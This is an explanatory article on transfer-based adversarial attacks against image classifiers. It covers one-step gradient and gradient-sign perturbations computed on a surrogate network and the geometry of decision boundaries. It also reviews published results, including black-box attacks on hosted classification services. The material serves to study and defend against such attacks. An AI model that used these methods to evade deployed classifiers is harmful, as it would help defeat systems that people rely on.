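# Why a small step along a substitute network's gradient makes image classifiers err

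## What does it mean to attack one classifier through the gradient of another?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "anemone fish" or "stop sign". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic whose numerical settings (the parameters) come from training on labelled pictures. An adversarial example is a picture that someone has altered slightly so that the classifier mislabels it, though a person would still name it correctly.

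The direct way to make an adversarial example is to use the classifier's own gradient, a list of slopes showing how the prediction responds to each pixel. An attacker usually cannot compute this gradient because the classifier's parameters are secret. But the attacker can train or download another network for the same task, called the surrogate, and use its gradient to alter the image. The hidden classifier, called the victim, often errs on the altered image as well. When a perturbation computed on the surrogate also makes the victim err, it has transferred.

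Small steps along one network's gradient also lead other networks into error, and it is not obvious why. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-Box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) compared the gradients of five large networks on the same pictures and found them almost perpendicular to one another, so a small step along one network's gradient should have little effect on the others.

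### Images, probabilities and the input gradient

A network receives a colour picture as a list of numbers. A common size is 224 by 224 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value, which makes 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers between 0 and 255. Listed in a fixed order, these numbers form a vector $x$, so every picture of this size is a point in a space of 150,528 dimensions. Altering a picture moves it to another point, and the difference between the two points, $\delta$, is the perturbation.

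From $x$ the network computes one score $z_j$ for each class. ImageNet, the photograph collection behind much of the work on transfer, has 1,000 classes. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_c = \frac{\exp(z_c)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j)}$$

The predicted label is the class with the highest probability, which is also the class with the highest score. During training, an algorithm adjusts the parameters to reduce a loss, a number that is large when the correct class $y$ gets little probability. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, which *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) writes in terms of both the probability and the scores:

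$$L = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_j \exp(z_j)$$

A network that gives the correct class a probability of 0.99 has a loss of about 0.01. At a probability of 0.01, the loss is about 4.6.

Unlike training, which adjusts the parameters, an attack holds them fixed and changes the picture. The input gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives the slope of the loss with respect to each of the picture's 150,528 pixel values, and it takes little computation. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, computed similar gradients with a single backward pass through the network to map which pixels a class score depends on most.

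The ground-truth region of a correctly classified picture is the set of pictures around it that the network still assigns to the correct class. The region ends at the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes. A picture's margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class, so it is positive inside the region, zero on the boundary and negative outside. The surrogate and the victim each have their own region around the same picture, and a perturbation transfers when it moves the picture outside both.

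### What the attacker knows and wants

Security researchers classify attacks by how much the attacker knows about the system. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, calls an attack "white-box" if the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture. In a "black-box" attack, the attacker has minimal knowledge or none, but may be able to send queries and read the replies. "Gray-box" covers everything in between, such as knowing the architecture but not the parameters. A transfer attack is white-box towards the surrogate and black-box towards the victim. In its purest form, the attacker has no contact with the victim before submitting the finished picture.

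Attacks also differ in their goals. An untargeted attack succeeds if the victim predicts any wrong class, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the victim predicts a wrong class that the attacker chose beforehand, such as "sea lion" for a photograph of a pug. Some papers write "non-targeted" instead of "untargeted", and many call the victim the "target model" even when the attack is untargeted.

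Published success rates aren't always directly comparable either, because researchers measure transfer in different ways. Liu and colleagues report the victim's accuracy on the perturbed pictures, so a low number means strong transfer. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a review of more than a hundred transfer attacks, instead reports the share of perturbed pictures that the victim gets wrong, which is 100% minus its accuracy. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow, 2016) defines transfer as a change in the victim's label, whether or not the original label was correct. This count can differ from the other two when the victim was already wrong about the clean picture. Liu and colleagues avoided the problem by testing only on pictures that all five of their networks classified correctly.

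### Measuring the size of a perturbation

The Euclidean norm of a perturbation is its ordinary straight-line length, $\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$. The maximum norm, $\|\delta\|_\infty$, is the largest change to any single pixel value. Euclidean lengths grow with the number of pixels and are hard to picture, so Liu and colleagues use the root mean square deviation, or RMSD:

$$\text{RMSD} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \delta_i^2} = \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sqrt{N}}$$

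Here $N$ is the number of pixel values, each on the 0 to 255 scale. RMSD is roughly the typical change per pixel value.

Wang and colleagues cap the maximum norm at 16/255, which they call common practice. The fraction assumes pixel values rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so on the 0 to 255 scale each value can move by at most 16. If no $\delta_i$ exceeds 16 in size, the sum of squares is at most $N \times 16^2$, so the RMSD is at most 16. It reaches 16 when every pixel value moves by the full amount. For a 224 by 224 colour picture, a step that moves every value by 16 has a Euclidean length of $16 \times \sqrt{150{,}528}$, or about 6,200, compared with about 99,000 for the distance from an all-black picture to an all-white one.

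### The two one-step attacks

Both of the simplest attacks compute the surrogate's input gradient once and take one step along it. They differ in how they turn the gradient into a step. The fast gradient step (FG) keeps the gradient's direction and gives it a fixed Euclidean length $B$:

$$x^* = \text{clip}\left(x + B\,\frac{\nabla_x L}{\|\nabla_x L\|_2}\right)$$

The fast gradient sign step (FGS, or FGSM for "fast gradient sign method") keeps only the sign of each slope and moves every pixel value by the same amount $\epsilon$:

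$$x^* = \text{clip}\left(x + \epsilon\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x L)\right)$$

"Clip" means setting values below 0 to 0 and values above 255 to 255. Clipping and slopes of exactly zero can make a step slightly smaller than its nominal size. FG changes pixel values with steep slopes a lot and the others hardly at all, whereas FGS spreads the change evenly. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) calls FG "Fast Gradient $L_2$". For a targeted attack, the attacker computes the loss for the chosen class instead of the correct one and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

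Papers disagree about which loss goes into these formulas, and for a single untargeted step the disagreement is harmless. Write $p$ for the probability of the correct class. Most authors use the cross-entropy $-\log p$, while Liu and colleagues use $\log(1-p)$. The chain rule gives

$$\nabla(-\log p) = -\frac{1}{p}\,\nabla p, \qquad \nabla \log(1-p) = -\frac{1}{1-p}\,\nabla p$$

The gradient of each loss is a positive number times $-\nabla p$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct class, so climbing either loss means moving in the direction in which $p$ falls fastest. At $p = 0.9$ the multipliers are about 1.1 and 10, which makes the second gradient nine times as long as the first. This difference doesn't affect the attack step, because FG rescales the gradient to a fixed length and FGS uses only the signs of its components.

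The raw score $z_y$ is another matter. Differentiating the logarithm of the softmax formula gives

$$\nabla \log p_y = (1-p_y)\,\nabla z_y - \sum_{j \neq y} p_j\,\nabla z_j$$

so the probability of the correct class can fall because its own score drops or because a rival's score rises. A step down the raw score takes no account of the rivals. Simonyan and colleagues ran into the same distinction from the other side. They wanted to generate pictures typical of a class, and they maximised its raw score because the probability can also be raised by suppressing other classes.

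A classifier with three grey input pixels and two classes, A and B, can illustrate all this. Its scores are $z_A = 0.02x_1 + 0.01x_2$ and $z_B = 0.02x_2 - 0.02x_3$. The starting image is (60, 130, 40), and its correct class is A. The scores for this image are 2.5 and 1.8, so the margin is 0.7 and the probability of A is about 0.67.

With only two classes, that probability depends on the margin alone. The margin is $0.02x_1 - 0.01x_2 + 0.02x_3$, and its gradient (0.02, −0.01, 0.02) has length 0.03. The unit vector along the negative gradient is (−2/3, 1/3, −2/3), so an FG step of length 30 changes the pixels by (−20, +10, −20). The margin drops by 30 × 0.03 = 0.9, from 0.7 to −0.2, and the probability of A falls to 0.45.

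| Step from (60, 130, 40) | New picture | Score of A | Score of B | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (60, 130, 40) | 2.50 | 1.80 | A |
| FG, length 30 | (40, 140, 20) | 2.20 | 2.40 | B |
| FGS, 16 per pixel | (44, 146, 24) | 2.34 | 2.44 | B |
| Down the raw score of A, length 30 | (33.2, 116.6, 40) | 1.83 | 1.53 | A |

In the last row, stepping down A's raw score lowers that score much further than FG does, but it also lowers B's score, and the picture stays in class A. The FG step has an RMSD of $30/\sqrt{3}$, about 17.3, and the sign step has one of exactly 16. If the attacker submits (40, 140, 20) to a second classifier with unknown weights, and that classifier also stops assigning the picture to class A, the perturbation has transferred.

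A change of this size is easy to see in a three-pixel image. In a photograph with 150,528 values, the same sum has far more terms, which gives the step its advantage over random noise.

### Where the method came from

Surrogate attacks predate their use on deep networks. *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (2017), the online version of a 2013 paper by Battista Biggio and colleagues, describes an attacker who knows the target classifier's type but not what it has learned. The attacker trains a surrogate on separate data, labeled by the target if possible, and attacks the surrogate's decision function instead. A follow-up, *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014), reports that such an attacker can reliably evade the real classifier.

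Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues first reported transfer between neural networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They used a slow iterative search to find the smallest perturbation that changed a network's answer, then tested the resulting pictures on other networks. In one experiment they split the 60,000 training pictures of MNIST, a collection of small handwritten digits, into two separate halves. Perturbations computed on a network trained on the first half caused an error rate of 26.2% in a network of a different size trained on the same half, and 5.9% in a network trained on the other half. Random noise of about the same size caused error rates between 2% and 3%, barely above those on clean digits, so the smallest perturbations had a real but slight effect across training sets. When the researchers enlarged the perturbations to an RMSD of about 25 on the 0 to 255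 scale, the two error rates rose to 98% and 43%, while noise of that size still caused under 3%.

A year later, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the one-step method. Goodfellow and his colleagues wanted to generate adversarial examples quickly enough to use them in training. They suspected that networks behave almost linearly near a picture, in which case one gradient should be enough. They showed that the sign step is the best perturbation under a maximum-norm limit when the loss is linear. In their tests, it made a standard type of network misread 89.4% of MNIST digits. They also noticed that different models that err on the same perturbed picture often agree on the wrong label.

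Both of these teams had trained the classifiers they attacked. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) instead attacked classifiers hosted by MetaMind, Amazon and Google, using only the labels these predicted. They began by asking MetaMind's classifier to label 150 digits and trained a surrogate (their word is "substitute") on the answers. They then stepped along the surrogate's gradient to make new images, had those labelled too, and repeated the cycle. The surrogate ended up with only 81.2% accuracy, yet sign steps computed on it made MetaMind's network misclassify 84.24% of the perturbed digits. A second surrogate, which started from 100 digits the researchers drew on a laptop trackpad, misclassified a third of the test set, but the attack still had a 78.72% success rate. Against Amazon and Google, surrogates trained with 800 queries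 each produced misclassification rates of 96.19% and 88.94%.

These figures are less alarming than they look, because the task was easy and the steps were large. The researchers chose the task, uploaded the MNIST data themselves and had each service train a model on it under their own account, though the model's parameters were kept secret from them. The steps changed pixel values by up to 0.3 of the full range, or 76 on the 0 to 255 scale, which is nearly five times the limit now common for photographs. People can still read a thick black digit on white paper after a change that large.

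Their other paper of that year showed that the attack can work even when the victim has no gradient. Decision trees sort pictures by a series of yes-or-no thresholds, so they have no slope to follow, but Papernot and colleagues found that a tree misclassified 87.42% of the digits perturbed with a simple linear model as surrogate. Neural networks were the most resistant in that comparison, with error rates between 0.82% and 38.27% depending on the kind of surrogate. Most of this early evidence came from small pictures. In the paper on hosted classifiers, Papernot and colleagues had also attacked their own network for recognising traffic signs in photographs shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, and it misclassified between 64% and 69% of the perturbed signs. Later in 2016 Liu and colleagues tested large networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They computed perturbations on each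 of five ready-made networks and tested them on the other four.

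## Why does a short step along the gradient leave the correct class when a random step does not?

An attacker who has a copy of a network can use its gradient directly, so the attack does not have to transfer from a substitute to a different network. A first-order approximation, which treats the network as a linear function near the original image, explains most of the attack's effect.

### The distance to the boundary

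Write $m(x)$ for the margin of a picture $x$, the correct class's lead in score. A small perturbation $\delta$ changes it to

$$m(x+\delta) \approx m(x) + \nabla m(x)\cdot\delta$$

The last term multiplies each pixel's change by the margin's slope for that pixel and adds up the results. It equals $\|\nabla m\|_2\,\|\delta\|_2\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the step and the gradient. For a step of given length, the margin falls most when $\cos\theta = -1$, which means stepping directly against the margin's gradient. Each unit of length then lowers the margin by $\|\nabla m\|_2$, so the margin reaches zero after a distance of

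$$r^* = \frac{m(x)}{\|\nabla m(x)\|_2}$$

In the three-pixel classifier above, the margin is 0.7 and its gradient has length 0.03, so the boundary is 0.7 / 0.03 ≈ 23.3 away, and the FG step of length 30 went past it. This formula is exact for the three-pixel classifier because that classifier is linear, but it is an estimate for a neural network.

With many classes, each rival $k$ has its own boundary with the correct class, at an estimated distance of $(z_y - z_k)/\|\nabla z_y - \nabla z_k\|_2$. The smallest of these distances estimates the shortest step that changes the prediction, and it doesn't always belong to the runner-up. If one rival trails by 5 points and the gap closes by 0.05 per unit of length, its boundary is 100 units away. If another trails by 6 points but the gap closes by 0.1 per unit, its boundary is only 60 units away.

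An FG step does not aim at any single boundary. Because the probabilities add up to one, the gradient of $\log p_y$ given earlier rearranges to

$$\nabla \log p_y = \sum_{j\neq y} p_j\,(\nabla z_y - \nabla z_j)$$

The negative gradient is thus a mixture of the directions towards all the rivals' boundaries, weighted by the rivals' probabilities. If one rival holds nearly all the remaining probability, the FG step points almost straight at that rival's boundary. Otherwise it points between the directions to several boundaries and usually has to be longer than $r^*$ to leave the correct class.

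### Why a random direction needs a much longer step

The effect of a random step also depends on its angle to the gradient. The squares of the $N$ components of a unit vector add up to one. In a random direction no component has an advantage, so each square averages $1/N$, and the component along the gradient has a typical size of $1/\sqrt{N}$. For a 224 by 224 colour picture that is 1/388. A random step of length $r$ therefore changes the margin by only about $r\|\nabla m\|_2/388$, and half the time it raises the margin. Lowering the margin all the way to zero typically takes a length of

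$$r_{\text{random}} \approx \sqrt{N}\; r^*$$

If a photograph has a margin of 8 and a margin gradient of length 0.08, the boundary is 100 away along the gradient. A step of that length has an RMSD of 100/388, or about a quarter of one brightness level. A random step needs a length of about 38,800 to reach the boundary, which is an RMSD of 100 and enough noise to obscure the photograph.

A short random step is very unlikely to cross the boundary. With this many dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and the gradient closely follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1/388. A random step of length 1,000, ten times the shortest distance to the boundary, crosses it only if the step's cosine with the downhill direction is at least 0.1. That is 39 standard deviations above the average and will never happen in practice. The chance of crossing is about 1 in 19,000 at length 10,000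 and about 16% at length 38,800.

### How tiny pixel changes add up

The sign step has its own version of the formula. Every pixel value moves by $\epsilon$ against its own slope, so the margin drops by $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute slopes and reaches zero at

$$\epsilon^* = \frac{m(x)}{\sum_i |\partial m/\partial x_i|}$$

In the three-pixel example the absolute slopes add up to 0.05, so $\epsilon^*$ is 14, and the sign step of 16 was just large enough. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats both formulas as cases of one rule, in which the gradient is measured in the norm "dual" to the one that limits the perturbation. This dual norm is the Euclidean length when the limit is Euclidean, and the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries when the limit is on the maximum norm.

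Suppose the slopes for the photograph follow a bell curve around zero. A gradient of length 0.08 then has an average absolute slope of about 0.000165, and the 150,528 absolute slopes add up to about 24.8. The sign step reaches the boundary when every pixel value moves by 8/24.8, or 0.32. Each of these changes lowers the margin by about 0.00005 on average, and together they lower it by 8. An ordinary image file stores whole numbers, so the smallest sign step it can hold is 1, about three times the 0.32 required here.

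If every value still moves by 0.32 but a coin toss decides whether it goes up or down, most of the contributions cancel. The margin then typically changes by about 0.026, some 310 times less than when the signs match the slopes. With matching signs, the total effect grows in proportion to the number of pixels, whereas with random signs it grows only with the square root of that number.

The comparison with random steps doesn't show that the shortest distance to the boundary is small. If the photograph's margin gradient had length 0.0008 instead of 0.08, the boundary would be 10,000 away, an RMSD of about 26, and the attack would leave plainly visible marks. A random step would still be about 388 times less effective than a step along the gradient. An explanation of adversarial examples also has to account for why the gradient is so steep compared with the margin.

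### Random networks

For one simple kind of network, mathematicians have proved that it is. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, studied networks with one hidden layer and random weights:

$$f(x) = \frac{a_1\psi(w_1\cdot x) + a_2\psi(w_2\cdot x) + \dots + a_k\psi(w_k\cdot x)}{\sqrt{k}}$$

The sign of $f(x)$ gives the class. The network has $k$ hidden units, indexed by $\ell$. Each $w_\ell$ is a random vector of length about 1, each $a_\ell$ is randomly +1 or −1, and the activation function $\psi$ is a fixed nonlinear function. The input has $d$ values (called $N$ above) and a length of $\sqrt{d}$, so a typical input value has a magnitude of about 1.

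The proof rests on the sizes of three quantities:

- **The output is of order 1.** Each term in the sum is about 1 in size. Adding $k$ such terms with random signs gives about $\sqrt{k}$, and the denominator brings this back to about 1.
- **The gradient's length is also of order 1.** The gradient is a similar sum of $k$ vectors, each about 1 long and pointing in unrelated directions, and the same cancellation applies.
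- **The curvature is at most of order $1/\sqrt{d}$, up to logarithmic factors.** Curvature here means how fast the gradient changes as the input moves. In any one direction chosen in advance it is only about $1/d$, because each $w_\ell$ has a squared component of about $1/d$ in that direction. Allowing for the worst of all possible directions raises the bound to $1/\sqrt{d}$.

The first two put the boundary at a distance of about 1 from an input of length $\sqrt{d}$, a relative distance of about $1/\sqrt{d}$. The third means that the gradient barely changes over a step that short, so the step crosses the boundary and the classifier's output changes sign.

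Bubeck and colleagues proved that the error in the first-order prediction is at most the predicted change in output times the largest relative change in the gradient along the step. They choose a step whose predicted change is at least ten times the size of the output, and show that the gradient changes by at most a tenth over that step. The output therefore changes by at least nine tenths of the predicted amount, which is far more than is needed to flip the class.

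This argument needs a smooth activation function, but ReLU, $\psi(t) = \max(0,t)$, has a kink at zero, where its curvature is undefined. For ReLU networks, Bubeck and colleagues instead bound how many hidden units switch on or off during the step. A step of length $R$ switches any given unit with probability roughly $R/\sqrt{d}$, again ignoring logarithms, so most of the gradient stays the same. They also tested random networks with up to six hidden layers. With one hidden layer and more than about 50 inputs and 50 hidden units, a single gradient step of suitable size flipped the sign of the output in all 10,000 trials. Deeper networks needed to be larger to reach 100%.

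The theorem covers only two classes and excludes networks whose width grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, removed the width limit and extended the result to deeper networks. They needed to prove only that the network is nearly linear along the gradient, not in every direction around the input. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) extends this line of work to convolutional networks, a standard design for images, also with random weights.

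The largest gap in the theory is that it describes networks with random weights, which can't recognise anything. Training could in principle make the gradient much steeper or much flatter. Montanari and Wu cite a 2022 result on trained two-layer ReLU networks, but it applies only when the number of training examples is at most about $\sqrt{d}$. For a 224 by 224 colour picture that is about 388 examples, while ImageNet networks train on more than a million.

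### Measured distances in trained networks

Measuring the shortest distance in a real network takes a search, because the network is not exactly linear. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) bases this search on the margin-over-gradient formula. Its algorithm estimates the distance to every rival's boundary, steps to the nearest one, and repeats with recomputed gradients until the prediction changes. It would finish in one step on a linear classifier and took fewer than three on real networks, which suggests that the linear estimate is already fairly good.

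The next table gives their results as a fraction of the picture's Euclidean length. The $1/\sqrt{N}$ column gives the order of magnitude expected from the theory of random networks. The last column gives the size of the smallest single sign step that fools the network on 90% of pictures.

| Network and pictures | $1/\sqrt{N}$ | Average shortest distance (DeepFool) | One sign step |
|---|---|---|---|
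| LeNet, MNIST | 0.036 | 0.20 | 1.0 |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.036 | 0.11 | 0.39 |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 0.018 | 0.023 | 0.12 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.018 | 0.030 | 0.13 |
| CaffeNet, ImageNet | 0.0026 | 0.0027 | 0.035 |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 0.0026 | 0.0019 | 0.047 |

CIFAR-10 is a collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes. For a photograph whose pixel values have a root mean square of 130, CaffeNet's figure of 0.0027 corresponds to an RMSD of about 0.35, close to the value in the invented example above.

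The distances for the ImageNet networks agree closely with $1/\sqrt{N}$, but this is probably partly luck, because the theorem gives only the order of magnitude and applies to untrained networks. The MNIST distances are three to six times larger than $1/\sqrt{N}$, perhaps because black digits on white paper are easy to tell apart.

On ImageNet, the sign steps are 13 to 25 times as long as the DeepFool perturbations, though in a linear network whose slopes follow a bell curve they would be only about 25% longer. The gap is wider partly because the sign step has one fixed size for all pictures, set by those that are harder to push across the boundary, whereas DeepFool stops as soon as each picture crosses it. Real slopes may also be concentrated in a few pixels, and curvature can bend the boundary away from the first gradient. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues don't separate these causes. When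 they instead measured the largest change to any pixel value, on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the sign step was only two to three times as large as DeepFool's.

Any such search can miss a shorter route, so the distances it finds are upper bounds. The shortest line from a point to a smooth surface meets the surface at a right angle, but DeepFool's final perturbation may not, so *Revisiting DeepFool* (2023) adds a step to correct this. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) combines several search algorithms and keeps the smallest perturbation that any of them finds for each picture. One of those algorithms still uses the margin-over-gradient formula for its first guess.

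Newer measurements also put the boundary very close to the pictures. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) searched for the shortest perturbations of 100 CIFAR-10 pictures, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. For a network with ordinary training, perturbations of length 0.1 cut the accuracy from 95% to 51%, and perturbations of length 0.25 cut it to 2%. These lengths are RMSDs of about 0.46 and 1.15 on the 0 to 255 scale. A uniform mid-grey picture of this size has a length of about 28, so about half the pictures lie within roughly 0.4% of a picture's length from the boundary, well below the 1.8% expected from $1/\sqrt{N}$.

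For full-sized photographs, *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* (2026) reports median distances between 1.30 and 1.49 on EfficientNet, a network design from 2019, using 100 ImageNet pictures. If the pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the pictures are 224 pixels wide, that is an RMSD of 0.85 to 1. The attack repeatedly queries the network, and the true distances may be considerably shorter. An earlier attack on the same network and pictures found a median of 16.33, so the figures depend heavily on the search method.

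### Testing the comparison with random noise

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved the square-root rule for linear classifiers and for curved ones whose boundary bends little enough, and they tested it on trained networks. Their version also covers cases between a fully random step and a fully adversarial one. If the attacker can choose the best combination of $m$ randomly picked directions, the required length is about $\sqrt{N/m}$ times the shortest distance. This ranges from moving along a single random line, when $m = 1$, to moving in any direction, when $m = N$.

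The rule was tested on 1,000 pictures for each of four networks. When the attacker could use only one hundredth of the dimensions, the rule predicted that the required perturbation would be ten times as long as the shortest one with no such limit. The measured average was 4% above the prediction for both ImageNet networks, and 5% and 10% above it for two small networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. This is very accurate for a formula with no adjustable constants. The result also means that a perturbation can be mostly random and still be too small to notice.

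There is less evidence for a single random direction. The published measurements go no lower than one hundredth of the dimensions, which for ImageNet pictures still leaves about 1,500 directions to combine. For $m = 1$, Fawzi and colleagues show one example, a photograph of a cauliflower on which the random noise needed to change the label is clearly visible. Their theorem is also loose in this case. At a typical setting, its bounds for a linear classifier run from about 0.3 to 33 times $\sqrt{N}\,r^*$, because a random direction can be almost perpendicular to the gradient.

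Curvature matters much more for random steps than for gradient steps. Over a sideways distance $L$, a boundary with curvature $\kappa$ bends away from a flat surface by about $\kappa L^2/2$. A random step travels about $\sqrt{N}\,r^*$, almost entirely sideways, so the bend is about $\kappa N r^{*2}/2$. The square-root rule holds only if this is small compared with $r^*$, which requires $\kappa r^*$ to be well below $2/N$. A gradient step travels only $r^*$, straight toward the boundary, so the boundary can bend far more without affecting it much. Fawzi and colleagues drew two-dimensional slices through the networks' decision regions and found the boundaries nearly flat, except at corners where two rival classes meet. In the slices for one network, the boundary was flat enough for the theorem to apply with a thousandth of the dimensions, though slices can miss bends in other directions.

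The factor of 388 is a good guide to the order of magnitude, but it should not be expected to hold exactly for a trained network. Szegedy and colleagues' noise tests on digits and tests on large ImageNet networks are both consistent with a random step having much less effect than a gradient step of the same length.

Recent general-purpose image models show a similar contrast between everyday distortions, which are not random noise, and gradient attacks. In *Beyond Classification* (2025), Meta's DINOv2 coped well with blur, JPEG compression, mirror images and the removal of colour, but its performance collapsed under a standard attack that takes repeated small gradient steps.

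### Another explanation for the short distance

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, explain the nearby boundary without relying on linearity. Starting from random noise, they generated many pictures that a network assigns to a class with at least 90% confidence, and estimated how many dimensions these pictures span. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, they span about 3,060 of 3,072 dimensions, while real photographs of one class span only about 20. They argue that if every class fills nearly all the dimensions, any picture is close to every class. Across 18 networks, those whose classes spanned fewer dimensions were harder to attack, as this explanation predicts.

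The idea is plausible, but the distances in its simplified model are far too long. The model represents a class as an ellipsoid and computes how far a random point lies from it. As the ellipsoid gains dimensions, the expected squared distance falls from about 500 to about 50, a distance of about 7. Paiton and colleagues found boundaries at about 0.1 on the same scale. The comparison is rough, since real photographs are not random points and a picture crosses the boundary before it reaches the region of 90% confidence. The number of dimensions alone still doesn't explain why the boundary is so close, or why a single gradient at the original picture is enough to find it. Linearity explains the second fact if the network is nearly linear over the length of the step.

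### Where the linear picture breaks down

The first-order estimate assumes a constant slope, but the margin can still reach zero if the slope flattens slowly enough. For the photograph with a margin of 8 and a slope of 0.08, the estimated distance is 100. If the slope flattens steadily as the picture moves and reaches zero at a distance of 200, the margin just reaches zero there too. If the slope reaches zero any earlier, the margin stops falling while it is still positive, and no step along that line leaves the correct class before the margin starts to rise again. In general, a steadily flattening slope must take at least twice the estimated distance to reach zero for the margin to reach zero.

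Some pictures seem to behave like this even in ordinary networks. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that on some datasets a single sign step always failed to fool the network on some pictures, however large they made $\epsilon$. In a linear network with unlimited pixel values, a large enough step would always succeed.

Adversarial training, in which developers add perturbed pictures with their correct labels to the training data, can produce the same behaviour on purpose or by accident. Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on one-step perturbations and found them fairly resistant to one-step attacks. As Bubeck and colleagues recount, Madry and colleagues showed in 2018 that such networks still fail when the attacker takes several smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each. A wrong class was still close to the original picture, but the gradient there no longer pointed reliably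 towards it. Training on multi-step perturbations gave better protection.

Paiton and colleagues found that adversarial training on perturbations of length up to 0.5 made networks' class boundaries flatter, rather than more curved, and moved them further from the images. At a perturbation length of 0.25, the ordinary network was right only 2% of the time, while the adversarially trained one was right 80% of the time. The trained network's accuracy fell to 36% at length 1 and 3% at length 2. Training method affected the boundaries' distance and curvature much more than architecture did.

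A flat boundary can therefore be near the picture or far from it. Flatness means that the first gradient reliably gives the direction to the boundary, and the ratio of the margin to the gradient's length determines how far the picture has to move. Goodfellow and colleagues' argument from linearity explains well why one step is enough to reach a nearby boundary, but why training leaves ordinary networks with such steep gradients is a separate question.

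The boundaries of ordinary networks are also more complex than a set of flat walls. Paiton and colleagues found the shortest perturbation that took each picture out of its correct class, then the shortest one at right angles to it, then a third at right angles to both, and so on. They found 50 such directions for every picture, and the distance needed to leave the class grew only slowly from one to the next. In the ordinary network, even the tenth direction led out of the correct class within a length of 0.25 for about nine pictures in ten. A linear classifier with ten classes has at most nine flat walls around each region, one for each other class, so it has at most nine such directions.

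## What does the region of correct classification look like along a surrogate's gradient?

The distances given so far mostly describe networks attacked through their own gradients. Transfer also depends on how far the victim's region of correct classification extends along the surrogate's gradient. Liu and colleagues mapped this region for five networks at once.

They downloaded ResNet-50, ResNet-101, ResNet-152, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, all already trained on ImageNet. The three ResNets share a design and differ mainly in their number of layers, which is the number in each name. VGG-16 and GoogLeNet each have a different design. The five networks' accuracy ranged from 68.3% for VGG-16 to 74.6% for ResNet-152 on ImageNet's validation pictures, which are kept separate from the training pictures. The researchers randomly chose 100 validation pictures that all five networks classified correctly.

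This rule makes the results easier to interpret, but it favours images that are easy to classify. VGG-16 alone misclassifies almost a third of the validation set, and the rule excludes those images. The 100 images in the sample probably have larger margins than average, and so wider ground-truth regions.

### A plane through one photograph

A region in 150,528 dimensions can't be drawn, but a flat slice through it can. Liu and colleagues took a photograph of an anemone fish, $x$, and two perpendicular directions of equal length. The first, $\delta_1$, is the gradient of VGG-16's loss, along which VGG-16's probability for "anemone fish" falls fastest. The second, $\delta_2$, is a random direction at right angles to it. Each point $(u, v)$ of the plane stands for the picture

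$$x + u\,\delta_1 + v\,\delta_2$$

The original photograph is at the centre. Moving right takes an FG step on VGG-16, and moving up or down adds random noise. The researchers gave these pictures to all five networks and coloured each point by the predicted label, which produced one map of the plane for each network.

On every map, "anemone fish" covers only a central area, which is narrower from left to right than from top to bottom. The first-order estimate predicts this shape for VGG-16, whose gradient sets the horizontal axis. The other four networks' areas are also narrower horizontally, although their own gradients point in other directions.

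The first wrong label to the right of the central area is "orange", meaning the fruit, on all three ResNets' maps. Anemone fish are often orange and white, so colour may explain the mistake, but Liu and colleagues didn't test this. Such complete agreement is not typical. Across the 100 pictures, when two ResNets both misclassified an FG-perturbed picture, their labels matched between 24% and 35% of the time, which is still far above the 0.1% or so expected from random wrong labels. Far from the centre the maps differ, even among the ResNets, and no map contains more than 21 of the 1,000 labels.

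### Why the opposite direction also leads out

Moving left from the centre raises VGG-16's probability for the correct label, "anemone fish", at least at first. But the leftward path also leaves the ground-truth region, and much sooner than a path in the random direction does.

Liu and colleagues explain this by the turning of the gradient. The direction $\delta_1$ is the steepest one at the original photograph, but the gradient has to be computed afresh at every other point. After the picture has moved a distance $t$ along a unit vector $\delta$, the log-probability of the correct class changes at the rate

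$$\frac{d}{dt}\log p_y(x+t\delta) = \|\nabla \log p_y(x+t\delta)\|_2\,\cos\theta(t)$$

where $\theta(t)$ is the angle between the path and the gradient at the point reached. On the leftward path this angle starts at zero. If the gradient turns by 60 degrees and keeps its length, the log-probability still rises at half its original rate. Once the gradient has turned by more than 90 degrees, the probability falls.

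A classifier with two classes and linear scores could never behave like this, because its margin would keep growing. With three or more classes it can happen even if every score is linear. As shown earlier, the gradient of $\log p_y$ is a mixture of the directions away from the rivals, weighted by their current probabilities. At the original picture the runner-up usually has most of the weight, so a leftward step moves away from it. A rival with almost no probability hardly affects the direction, so the step may move towards that rival.

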